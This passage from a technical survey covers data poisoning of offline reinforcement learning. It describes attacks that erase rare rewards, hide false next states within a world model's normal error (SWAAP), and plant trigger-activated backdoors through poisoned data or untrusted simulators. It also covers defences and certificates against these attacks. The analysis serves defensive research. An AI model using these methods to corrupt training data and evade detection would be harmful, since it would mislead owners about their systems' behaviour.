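In the second environment, the rare pair's rewards of 1 make up at most about 1% of the dataset, so the attacker can often change all of them to 0. The dataset then looks exactly like one from the first environment. A learner that always picks the ordinary pair loses 0.1 per step in the second environment, and one that always picks the rare pair loses 0.1 per step in the first. A learner that divides its time evenly between the two pairs loses 0.05 per step in either environment, or about 5 over 100 steps.

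Zhang and colleagues introduce the idea with an attacker who inflates the rare pair's rewards, but in the proof the attacker erases them. Erasing them leaves nothing to detect, because every false reward is 0, the most common value in the log. (Their theorem says that no algorithm can beat the limit with a probability above 1/4. The proof supports a weaker claim, that every algorithm fails in one of the two environments with at least some fixed probability.)

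The attacker changes only rewards, and both environments have the same dynamics, so even a learner that knows the dynamics perfectly can't tell the environments apart. This limits what any defence based on the dynamics can guarantee. But the bound describes a worst case in which every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward. At the delivery robot's junction, the reward depended only on where the robot arrived, so the owner could combine the dock's rewards from left and right turns. Accurate dynamics can still reduce the loss in environments where rewards are shared in this way.

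The bound also shows that robustness becomes impossible once d reaches about 1/ε. With 100 pairs and ε at 1%, the attacker can rewrite every record of the rarest pair. The best methods for estimating a single average from contaminated data have errors that do not grow with the dimension. But an offline learner has to estimate many averages from one pool of data, and the attacker can falsify only one of them, even if the learner decides in advance how often to sample each pair.

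### Robust value iteration and coverage

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose loss comes fairly close to this limit. Robust least-squares value iteration works backwards from the end of the task:

1. It splits the dataset at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. Starting with the last step, it fits the target r + V(s') as a linear function of φ(s,a). The regression method has to tolerate a share ε of arbitrary data points.
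3. If the data don't cover every pair well, it subtracts a pessimistic penalty.
4. It chooses the action with the highest value and uses that value as V for the step before.

The regression guarantee allows any part of a data point to be false, so the algorithm never needs to know which field someone changed.

The strength of the guarantee depends on coverage. Under uniform coverage, the data cover every direction in feature space, and ξ measures how well they cover the least-covered one. In a table, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the records. If the rewards are not very noisy, corruption then adds a loss of at most order H³ε/ξ, however much data the learner has. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d, this bound is at best of order H³dε, which exceeds the unavoidable loss by a factor of H².

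That factor makes the bound very weak in long tasks. Ignoring constants, with H = 100 and ξ = 0.05, the bound falls below 100, the largest possible return, only if fewer than five records in a million are false.

Real datasets seldom have uniform coverage. A hospital's records, for instance, contain few examples of treatments that doctors consider dangerous. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that requires the data to cover only one good policy. They measure this coverage with κ, which in the tabular case is the same coverage ratio as the constant M in Yang and colleagues' theory. Under this bound, the loss from corruption is of order H²d√(κε).

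The penalty is necessary in this case. In the tabular setting it is roughly H√(ε/ν), where H is the horizon, ε is the fraction of records the attacker can corrupt, and ν is the state-action pair's share of the data. If ε is 1%, a pair with a quarter of the records has a penalty of 0.2H. A pair with 1% of the records has a penalty of H, which is enough to rule it out. This is reasonable, because the attacker could have written all of that pair's records.

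This bound, like the one in the Robust IQL theorem, grows with the square root of the amount of corruption. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better penalty could remove the square root.

### Why the learner has to know how much is false

Calculating the penalty requires a value for ε. With uniform coverage, the algorithm doesn't need ε as long as its regression method doesn't either. Zhang and colleagues prove that without uniform coverage, no algorithm that isn't given ε can both approach the best policy on every clean dataset and stay safe on corrupted ones.

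Suppose 1% of a robot's recorded turns are to the left, all with a reward of 1, and the rest are to the right, with an average reward of 0.5. Turning left may always earn 1, or it may always earn 0 and someone changed the recorded rewards. Both explanations produce the same dataset. An algorithm that does well on all clean data has to choose left, and if the rewards are false, it earns 0.5 less on average than it would by turning right. An algorithm designed for data that may be up to 1% false can choose right. An online learner could test which explanation is true by turning left a few times.

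### Giving less weight to unusual records

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to nonlinear models and to tampering during data collection. In its setting, the attacker changes the reward and the next state before the data collector sees them.

The corruption level, ζ, is a running total of how far the tampering shifts the average Bellman target at each step. If someone pushes a delivery robot off course, the push adds to ζ. The later steps add nothing, because they follow the true dynamics from wherever the robot ended up. A hostile operator who only chooses bad actions also adds nothing to ζ, although those actions may reduce the data's coverage.

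Their method divides each record's squared error by

σ² = max(1, u/α),

where u is the record's uncertainty and α sets how uncertain a record must be before it loses weight. The uncertainty measures how much two value functions could disagree about this record while nearly agreeing on the rest of the data. In a linear model, 1/u² is roughly the number of similar records. Because u itself depends on the weights, the algorithm recalculates both until the weights settle.

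The weighting reduces the influence of rare records, where an attacker has the most power. But the weight depends only on the state and action, so true and false outcomes for the same pair get the same weight. In the tabular case, this leaves the pair's average unchanged, and the benefit comes from the pessimistic penalty, which becomes smaller for common pairs and larger for very rare ones. When pairs share features, the weights also prevent a few unusual records from distorting the estimates for common situations.

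In a linear MDP, the part of the loss due to corruption is of order dζ/n, where n is the number of episodes. Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. With d = 20, ζ = 50 and 10,000 episodes, the term is 0.1. With ten times as many episodes and the same ζ, it falls to 0.01. As with RIQL's bound, more data doesn't shrink the term if a fixed share of the data is false. Ye and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on the order of this term.

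The abstract's claim that the result needs coverage of only a single policy is true of the first bound, but that bound contains a coverage measure that depends on the weights. The dζ/n bound assumes a "well-explored" dataset, which in a linear model amounts to uniform coverage. The theory also requires a known ζ, whereas α is tuned in the experiments.

The practical version, UWMSG, trains ten Q-networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Ye and colleagues compared it with MSG, the same method without the weights, on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They corrupted either the rewards or the next states, randomly or adversarially. UWMSG did better in all 12 tests, with an average return of 2,212.8 to MSG's 1,083.6.

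The method helped less evenly than this average suggests. HalfCheetah has much larger returns than the other two robots and accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, with two of its four tests accounting for more than half. Some improved results were still poor. With adversarial rewards on HalfCheetah, UWMSG's return of 1,016.7 corresponds to a normalized score of about 10. The tests did not corrupt states or actions. They also altered existing datasets, so they did not reproduce the knock-on effects of tampering during collection.

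### Problems with many features

The earlier bounds are useless when a dataset has more features than trajectories. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect the rewards and dynamics, though the learner doesn't know which. The attacker may alter a fraction ε of whole trajectories.

With uniform coverage, the loss from corruption is of order H³s√ε/ξ. If the data cover only one good policy, the loss is of order H³√(κsε). Neither expression contains d. This doesn't contradict the unavoidable loss of order Hdε, because the proof of that result uses environments where each of the d pairs has its own transition probabilities, and the sparsity assumption rules out such environments.

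When there is enough data for both bounds to apply, the older one can be smaller. With uniform coverage and features on the same scale, the older bound is proportional to ε√d and the new one to s√ε. If ten of 10,000 features matter, both quantities equal 1 when ε is 1%, and the older one is smaller at any lower ε. The new result's main advantage is therefore that it applies when data are scarce.

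Tran and colleagues also explain why robust value iteration may fail in such problems when coverage is limited. Its penalty has to be large enough for every state and action. Since the relevant features are unknown, the penalty has to allow for the worst set of features separately for each pair, which makes it excessive. Their alternative is an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program (the critic) evaluates a policy and another (the actor) improves it. The critic evaluates one fixed policy at a time, so its estimate has to be pessimistic only about that policy's total return from the starting state.

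The best version of this method is impractical to compute. A faster regression method increases the dependence on corruption from √ε to ε^¼. Even then, the critic must solve a problem for which Tran and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm.

### Learning from human preferences

Some datasets contain no rewards. Instead, people compare two trajectories and say which they prefer, and the learner infers the rewards from their choices. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow an attacker to alter a share ε of these comparisons, including the trajectories themselves.

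Their method estimates the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood. It fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit the model worst, and fits the model again to the rest. It repeats this until the fit stops improving, choosing again each time from all the comparisons. Trimming alone works only when the trajectories are genuine, so the method filters out suspicious ones before it estimates the rewards. It then passes the estimated rewards to a robust offline learner, such as Zhang and colleagues'.

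*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends this to several agents, each with its own preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The paper explains why preference data must cover rewards and transitions separately. A comparison depends only on the difference between two trajectories. If a robot spends the same time on a ramp in both trajectories of every comparison, the log can record exactly where the ramp leads but contain no information about its reward.

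The table shows how the loss from corruption grows with ε in these results.

| Type of data | What the data must cover | Loss grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards | Every direction | ε |
| Recorded rewards | One good policy | √ε |
| Recorded rewards, few relevant features | Every direction | √ε |
| Recorded rewards, few relevant features | One good policy | √ε, or ε^¼ with faster regression |
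| Human preferences | Every direction | Almost ε |
| Human preferences | One good policy, measured by a relative condition number | ε^¼ |
| Human preferences | One good policy, measured by a generalized coverage ratio | √ε |
| Preferences of several agents | Every direction | Almost ε |
| Preferences of several agents | One equilibrium and each agent's departures from it | √ε |

At a corruption rate of 1%, ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^¼ is about 0.32. The theorems that assume the least about coverage therefore tend to give the weakest guarantees.

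Some of the algorithms would also take far too long to run. Mandal and colleagues' method for the ε^¼ result on human preferences may need on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of the robust learner, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ when H = 100, d = 20 and ε = 1%. Their method for the √ε result needs far fewer.

Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that change in response to the policy, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes. The error again grows with √ε, even though they assume that the data cover every state-action pair.

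### Certificates from a vote

All these theorems compare the learned policy with an unknown optimal policy, and most leave constants unspecified. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on certified defences, argue that such bounds offer qualitative insight but can't certify how robust a particular policy is. A certificate gives a number, such as how many trajectories someone could alter without changing the policy's action in a given state.

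*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provided the first such certificates for offline reinforcement learning under general poisoning. It divides the trajectories into groups, trains a policy on each, and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. Each trajectory belongs to only one group, so altering it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for turning left. Each policy that switches sides reduces the lead of 20 by two, so left still wins 26 to 24 after nine switches, and a tenth would produce a tie. Left is therefore guaranteed to win after changes to any nine trajectories, whether the attacker falsifies one reward in each or rewrites them completely.

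The argument also works in reverse, when the data may already include false trajectories. If the vote on that data is 35 to 15, and no more than nine trajectories are false, the clean data would have produced the same action. But the certificate doesn't show that the action is good, because COPA can also certify a bad action, such as driving the robot into a ditch, if the clean data would have produced it.

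COPA can also certify a minimum total reward. It finds every action that an attacker could force at each state, then follows all the resulting paths. The number of paths grows exponentially, so this works only for short runs in deterministic environments with a limited set of actions. According to Liu and colleagues, COPA could search only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in the Atari game Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

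### Certificates from differential privacy

Liu and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique developed for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. It ensures that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result, which limits how much a false record can influence a policy.

To achieve this, their training method limits how far each transition can move the network's weights and adds random noise to every update. A second version limits the influence of each whole trajectory instead. They train 50 policies, each with different noise.

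Let k measure how much the altered records can shift the probabilities. Any probability can change by at most a factor of eᵏ, apart from a small allowance δ. More false records increase k, and more training noise reduces it. The average return J then satisfies

J(poisoned) ≥ e⁻ᵏ · (J(clean) − bδ),

where b is the largest possible return. If δ is negligible, the policy keeps at least 61% of its return when k is 0.5, and at least half when k is 0.69. A refinement called Rényi differential privacy, which tracks the effect of many training steps more precisely, gave Liu and colleagues better certificates.

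The same reasoning applies to single actions. If 70% of the policies choose left and 30% choose right, false records can reduce left's share to 0.7e⁻ᵏ and raise right's to 0.3eᵏ. Ignoring δ and sampling error, left remains the more common choice as long as k is below 0.42. Unlike COPA's reward certificate, the bound on average return also holds in random environments and with continuous actions.

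### How much tampering the certificates allow

Liu and colleagues certify that performance on Freeway falls by less than half when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are corrupted. They give COPA's limit as 0.008%. On Breakout, the limits are 2.05% for their method and 0.0075% for COPA.

The improvement is probably smaller than these percentages make it look. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. The two methods also certify different things, since COPA's limit applies to specific, shortened runs and the new method's limit applies to the average return.

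The certificates for single actions allow a fairer comparison. The table shows results for DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, with 50 policies per method. The tolerance is the number of trajectories that can be altered without changing the action, averaged over states.

| Training | Freeway, clean return | Freeway, tolerance | Breakout, clean return | Breakout, tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
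| No defence | 20.1 | none certified | 385.4 | none certified |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At medium noise, where the two methods have similar clean returns, the new method tolerates almost six times as many altered trajectories as the other on Freeway, but only about 15% more on Breakout. These tolerances are averages, so in some states far fewer altered trajectories may be enough to change the action.

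Certificates tolerate far less corruption when an attacker can edit single transitions anywhere in the file. At medium noise on Freeway, the certificate for single actions allows an average of 145.5 altered transitions out of two million, or about 0.007%. Changing one transition in each of 70 trajectories would also use up the whole 7.17% allowance for trajectories. Tests of RIQL and similar methods usually corrupt 30% of transitions. Those methods have no certificate at that rate, and the existing certificates only cover much lower rates.

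### What the certificates cost

Both defences reduce performance on clean data. On Freeway, even low noise lowers the return by 16%. On Breakout, high noise lowers it by 30% with DQN and by 74% with another algorithm, C51. On HalfCheetah, the return falls by 6% to 14%. The guarantee of keeping half the return applies to this weakened policy, so on Freeway with high noise it would mean a return of 8, or 40% of what undefended training achieves.

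Some of this loss in performance is hard to avoid, because a policy that a few false records can't change will also learn little from a few true ones. If only nine trajectories show how to recover from a skid, at most nine of COPA's 50 policies will have been trained on one, and the other 41 can easily outvote them. Differential privacy has a similar effect because it limits the influence of every trajectory, including the rare and valuable ones.

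The certificate for average return also needs an estimate of J(clean), which an offline learner may not have. Liu and colleagues estimated it by running their policies in the game 500 times. Anyone who could do that safely in the real environment could measure the finished policy directly, without a certificate. This certificate is more useful for planning, for example when a company has a clean dataset and a simulator and wants to know how much harm future tampering could do. The certificates for single actions need no test runs.

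Finally, the owner needs a reason to believe that the number of false records is within the certified limit. *COPA*, by Wu and colleagues, encourages researchers to check whether its constraints on the attacker match their own situation. If each robot in a fleet uploads ten trajectories, a tolerance of 58 trajectories covers five hostile robots, but someone who can edit the whole file could change more than 58.

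## Whether an attacker can corrupt the dynamics unnoticed

Certified limits on the harm from tampering hold only when few records are false. When more are false, an owner who relies on the recorded dynamics has to detect the tampering. Researchers who favour this approach expect false next states to stand out, because all the trajectories come from the same environment and false transitions should conflict with genuine ones. Critics reply that no learned model predicts perfectly, so a careful attacker can keep false next states within the model's normal error.

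Suppose a model of the heating system predicts the next room temperature with a typical error of 0.2 °C, and an attacker raises some readings by 0.2 °C when the boiler is off. Few of the altered readings look unusual, but a learner may conclude from them that the house stays warm without heating.

### An attack on a world model

The most direct test so far is *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, from June 2026, which describes an attack called SWAAP. The victim trains a world model on a million clean transitions, then fine-tunes it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker may alter the next state in up to 10% of the new transitions (500), but not the current states, actions or rewards.

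In the main tests, the attacker knows the model's design, its weights before fine-tuning and its training loss, and can collect clean data from a copy of the environment. The attacker first searches for a world model that leads to bad plans but stays close to the true dynamics, then chooses false next states that steer ordinary fine-tuning towards that model. A penalty keeps these false states about as far from the clean model's predictions as genuine next states usually are.

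The victim, TD-MPC2, uses its world model to compare sequences of actions three steps ahead. Its return fell in all 12 simulated tasks, by between 4% and 25% and by 13% on average. The table shows five of these tasks. "Random aim" is a control that steers the model towards randomly distorted dynamics. "Data deviation" is the average distance between the recorded next states and a clean model's predictions, relative to the size of the predictions. "Model error" is the world model's error when the agent runs in the true environment.

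| Task | Clean return | After SWAAP | Random aim | Data deviation, clean → attacked | Model error, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog running | 637 | 478 | 607 | 5.1% → 5.2% | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Hand twirling a pen | 3,574 | 2,771 | 3,024 | 5.6% → 5.6% | 5.7% → 10.1% |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 775 | 826 | 9.0% → 9.0% | 9.2% → 11.0% |
| Arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,641 | 1,476 | 8.0% → 8.1% | 8.0% → 17.1% |
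| Cheetah running | 838 | 806 | 830 | 2.8% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 3.6% |

Aiming the errors at random caused an average loss of 7%, more than half the loss from the full attack, and on the pushing task it did more harm than the full attack. Small, well-hidden errors can therefore do damage even if the attacker doesn't search for the most harmful ones.

These settings prioritized concealment. With slightly less weight on it, the humanoid's return fell by 40%, from 866 to 521, though returns varied widely between episodes. Under the same settings, altering 1% of the transitions had little effect, and altering 30% cut the return to 242. The attack also worked on a world model that plans from images, where altering 15% of the data lowered the success rate from 92% to 77%.

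### How the defences fared

The defenders had a reference model trained only on clean data, which few owners of an offline dataset would have. Filtering uses this model to flag transitions with unusually large prediction errors. The average deviation barely changed in most tasks, but this is limited evidence that a filter would find little, because the averages cover the whole fine-tuning set, at least 90% of which is genuine. If the altered records account for all of the rise of 0.6 percentage points in the cheetah task, the rise among those records would be about 6 points, and a filter might catch some of them.

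Sequential screening adds up the evidence along a trajectory. At each step, the CUSUM detector takes the prediction error, subtracts the usual error and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It flags the trajectory if the total climbs too high. On the pushing task, it flagged 8% of the tampered trajectories and 6% of the clean ones, which is close to guessing. It flagged 40% of the tampered ones when the attack put little weight on concealment. On the humanoid task, it flagged one of ten tampered trajectories and one of ten clean ones, a sample too small for a precise estimate.

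TRIM repeatedly discards the transitions with the largest prediction errors, here 20%, and trains on the rest. It made the damage worse, with the humanoid's return at 183 with trimming and 521 without it, although both figures varied widely. The experimenters suspect that the false transitions cause TRIM to discard genuine ones. But even if every discarded transition were genuine, the false share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, and in a separate test a false share of 20% still gave a return of 317. TRIM may therefore have removed genuine transitions that were especially important for training the model, such as those from situations that are hard to predict.

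All three defences measure the size of the prediction errors, which the attack's penalty controls. The attacker also used the same reference model as the defenders. Checking the direction of the errors might work better, because false next states have to push the model consistently one way. Suppose 500 of 5,000 heating records have an error of +0.2 °C, while genuine errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. No single false record stands out, but the average error is 0.02 °C, about seven times its standard error. An attacker could respond by confining the bias to a few situations with too few records for a reliable average.

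The main version of SWAAP also changes only one of the two stored copies of each state, so comparing the copies in an ordered log would expose it. Another version, which changes both copies, still lowered the humanoid's return from 868 to 784 with 5% of the states altered, but the average deviation rose from 9.0% to 10.2%. Each false state affects two transitions, so this rise would come from about a tenth of the transitions, whose deviation would have more than doubled. The experimenters do not report how CUSUM performed against this version, the relevant one for logs of whole trajectories.

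In the main tests, the attacker writes false values into the model's internal features. In a preliminary test, the attacker instead altered raw observations without knowing the victim's exact weights, and returns fell by 19% on one task and 18% on another. However, this test used the same low weight on concealment with which CUSUM had caught 40% of the tampered trajectories on the pushing task.

### From fine-tuning to learning from scratch

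A learner trained from scratch would be harder to steer in some ways. SWAAP's calculations depend on the victim's starting weights, and the effect of a false record changes as those weights change during training. Random starting weights change far more than weights that need only fine-tuning.

The attacker would probably also have to alter more records. Five hundred false transitions are 10% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 but only 0.05% of a million. When the experimenters enlarged the set from 5,000 to 25,000 and kept 500 false transitions, the false share fell by four fifths, to 2%, but the humanoid's loss fell only by about half, from 40% to 22%.

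An offline learner is more vulnerable in other ways. It has no clean training to counteract the false records, and a detector would usually have to learn from the suspect log itself, as the diffusion-based detector does.

The harm also depends on the type of learner. TD-MPC2 plans with its world model, so false dynamics directly affect its choice of actions. IQL has no world model, and false next states affect it only through V(s'). SWAAP shows that well-hidden changes to next states can do harm, but it doesn't show how much they would harm IQL or other offline learners trained from scratch.

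Two recent attacks on offline learners are claimed to be stealthy, but neither was tested against a check on the dynamics. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) divide a fixed budget of changes among records in proportion to their Bellman errors, which cut CQL's return on Walker2d from 3,718 to 681. They claim the attack evades statistical and spectral detectors but report no detector tests.

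In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) alter 5% of the records to plant a backdoor that makes the policy misbehave when a certain pattern appears in the state. They keep each feature within its normal range but acknowledge that the pattern violates the learned dynamics, so a consistency check might find it.

### When a real jump looks like a false reading

Consistency checks work less well in very random environments. Sun, Wang and Luo (2026), in *State estimations and noise identifications with intermittent corrupted observations*, study a filter that tracks a changing quantity through several unreliable sensors and estimates what share of the readings are corrupt. Let Q be the variance of the quantity's own random changes, R the variance of ordinary sensor noise and E the extra variance that corruption adds. If the filter knew the previous value exactly, the surprise in a new reading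 would have a variance of

Q + R for a clean reading, and Q + R + E for a corrupt one.

In the tests of randomness, R is 1 and E is 10. When Q is 0.05, the standard deviation of the surprise is about 1.0 without corruption and 3.3 with it, so a large surprise probably means corruption. When Q is 10, the standard deviations are 3.3 and 4.6, so a large surprise is only weak evidence of corruption. In the simulations, the filter estimated the corruption rate well when Q was below 0.1. When Q was large, it counted real jumps as faults and greatly overestimated the rate.

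More sensors help, because a real jump affects all of them at once. In one test with 200 sensors, the filter kept tracking the true value when only about 16% of the readings were uncorrupted. Later readings also help, as they do when repairing false states. But Sun and colleagues simulate random faults, and an attacker could falsify both the later readings and those from other sensors.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can exploit randomness. The attacker falsifies what a trained policy (the victim) observes, not its training data. In the paper's simplest example, the environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the best action depends on the state. Without an attack, the victim's average return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces it to 0, but the victim then sees A two thirds of the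 time and can detect the change.

If the attacker instead lies every time the state is A and half the time when it is B, the victim sees each state as often as before. No statistical test on the victim's observations can detect this attack, and the victim's average return is only 1/6.

An attacker can't falsify training data in a way that is both harmful and perfectly concealed. If the false log had exactly the same probability distribution as a clean one, a learner would on average learn equally good policies from both. To do harm, the attacker has to change how often something happens in the log, and to detect the attack, the owner has to tell that change from chance.

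At the delivery robot's junction, Left reaches the dock 80% of the time. Suppose a log of 100 attempts records 80 arrivals, and an attacker changes six of them to failures, leaving 74. An uncorrupted log would show 74 or fewer arrivals almost one time in ten, so even an owner who knew the true rate would have little reason for suspicion. Making Left look worse than Right, which reaches the dock 30% of the time, would take 51 changes, and chance could not plausibly explain so large a drop.

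Hidden changes can therefore reverse a decision at the junction only when the options have nearly equal value, so a mistake loses little reward. In longer tasks, where small errors in the dynamics accumulate, the loss could be much larger.

### Using a small set of trusted records

Most owners don't know the true rates, so they need information that the attacker could not alter. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) uses a small set of vetted trajectories, such as recordings made under supervision, and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the suspect ones. If the classifier gives a suspect trajectory a probability d of being vetted, that trajectory's weight is d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2. A policy then learns to imitate the suspect trajectories according to these weights.

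The vetted set held 20% of the expert trajectories. Pandian and Baheri falsified the rewards, states, actions or next states in 20% to 100% of the training trajectories. Their method kept over 80% of its clean performance when up to 60% of the trajectories were falsified. Ordinary behaviour cloning would keep about 52% at 60% falsified, according to their approximate formula.

They also prove a bound on the policy's imitation loss that does not depend on the false share, α. The bound requires the upper limit on the weights to be at least 1/(1 − α), so a limit of 2 covers false shares only up to 50%, and a false share of 60% would require a limit of 2.5. Using 2 instead may matter little in practice, because if the classifier works well, it reduces the weights of all the clean trajectories about equally.

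The size of the benefit that Pandian and Baheri report is doubtful because one of their results is hard to explain. On HalfCheetah, their method scored over 10,000 even when every training trajectory had noisy actions. Weights can't restore good actions that are missing from the data, and they state that they do not train the policy on the vetted set. Their dataset is also labelled "medium", and policies that Zhao and colleagues trained on medium HalfCheetah data scored only about 4,700 when the backdoor was inactive.

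The corruption in these tests was also not designed to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew how the classifier worked could make false trajectories resemble vetted ones. The owner can't detect small changes with a small vetted set. Estimating Left's success rate with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 400 vetted left turns.

One could also test a finished world model on vetted transitions before using it. In SWAAP's pushing task, the model's error rose from 8.0% to 17.1%. Part of this increase may have occurred because the misled agent reached states that are harder to predict, so the increase on vetted data could be smaller.

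### When someone alters the training environment

Vetted records from the training environment don't help if someone has altered the environment itself. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) considers attackers who change physical properties such as the friction of a surface. Every record then correctly describes the altered environment, and the next states are consistent with one another. The policy fails in the real environment because the dynamics there are different. The owner needs knowledge of the real environment to detect the attack.

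Their remedy uses a trusted server that learns a general model of the dynamics from ten similar systems. A poisoned agent adapts this model using two episodes from the real environment, then uses the adapted model to repair its policy. In a small grid world, this restored good performance even when attackers had altered half of the ten training environments. Two episodes were not enough without the shared model. An offline learner can't collect even two episodes, although its owner might be able to supply a few supervised runs.

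A malicious simulator can also cause harm without changing the physics. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the simulator sometimes carries out a different action from the one the learner chose. Each movement is still a possible result of some action, and the trained policy performs normally until a trigger appears. The backdoor also worked on a real robot.

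The victims in these tests learned online. If someone saved such runs as an offline dataset that included the chosen actions, the owner could repeat those actions in a trusted simulator and look for mismatched outcomes.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

SWAAP's attacker prepared for checks on the size of prediction errors, but not for a wider check on the dynamics. A more decisive experiment would store whole trajectories and train an offline learner from scratch. The owner's check would cover the size and direction of prediction errors, whether neighbouring states agree, and how the log differs from a vetted set of records. The attacker would know exactly how the check works but would not see the vetted records. The attacker would try to do as much harm as possible while the check flags tampered logs no more often than clean ones, for example 5% of the time.

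For comparison, a second attacker would change only the rewards, in the same number of records. If false next states that escape the check did much less harm than false rewards, owners would have good reason to rely on the dynamics. If they did as much harm or more, owners would have no special reason to trust the recorded next states.

The experimenters would have to repeat the test with vetted sets of different sizes and with different amounts of randomness in the environment. Testing only on the usual robots, which are almost deterministic, would favour the owner.
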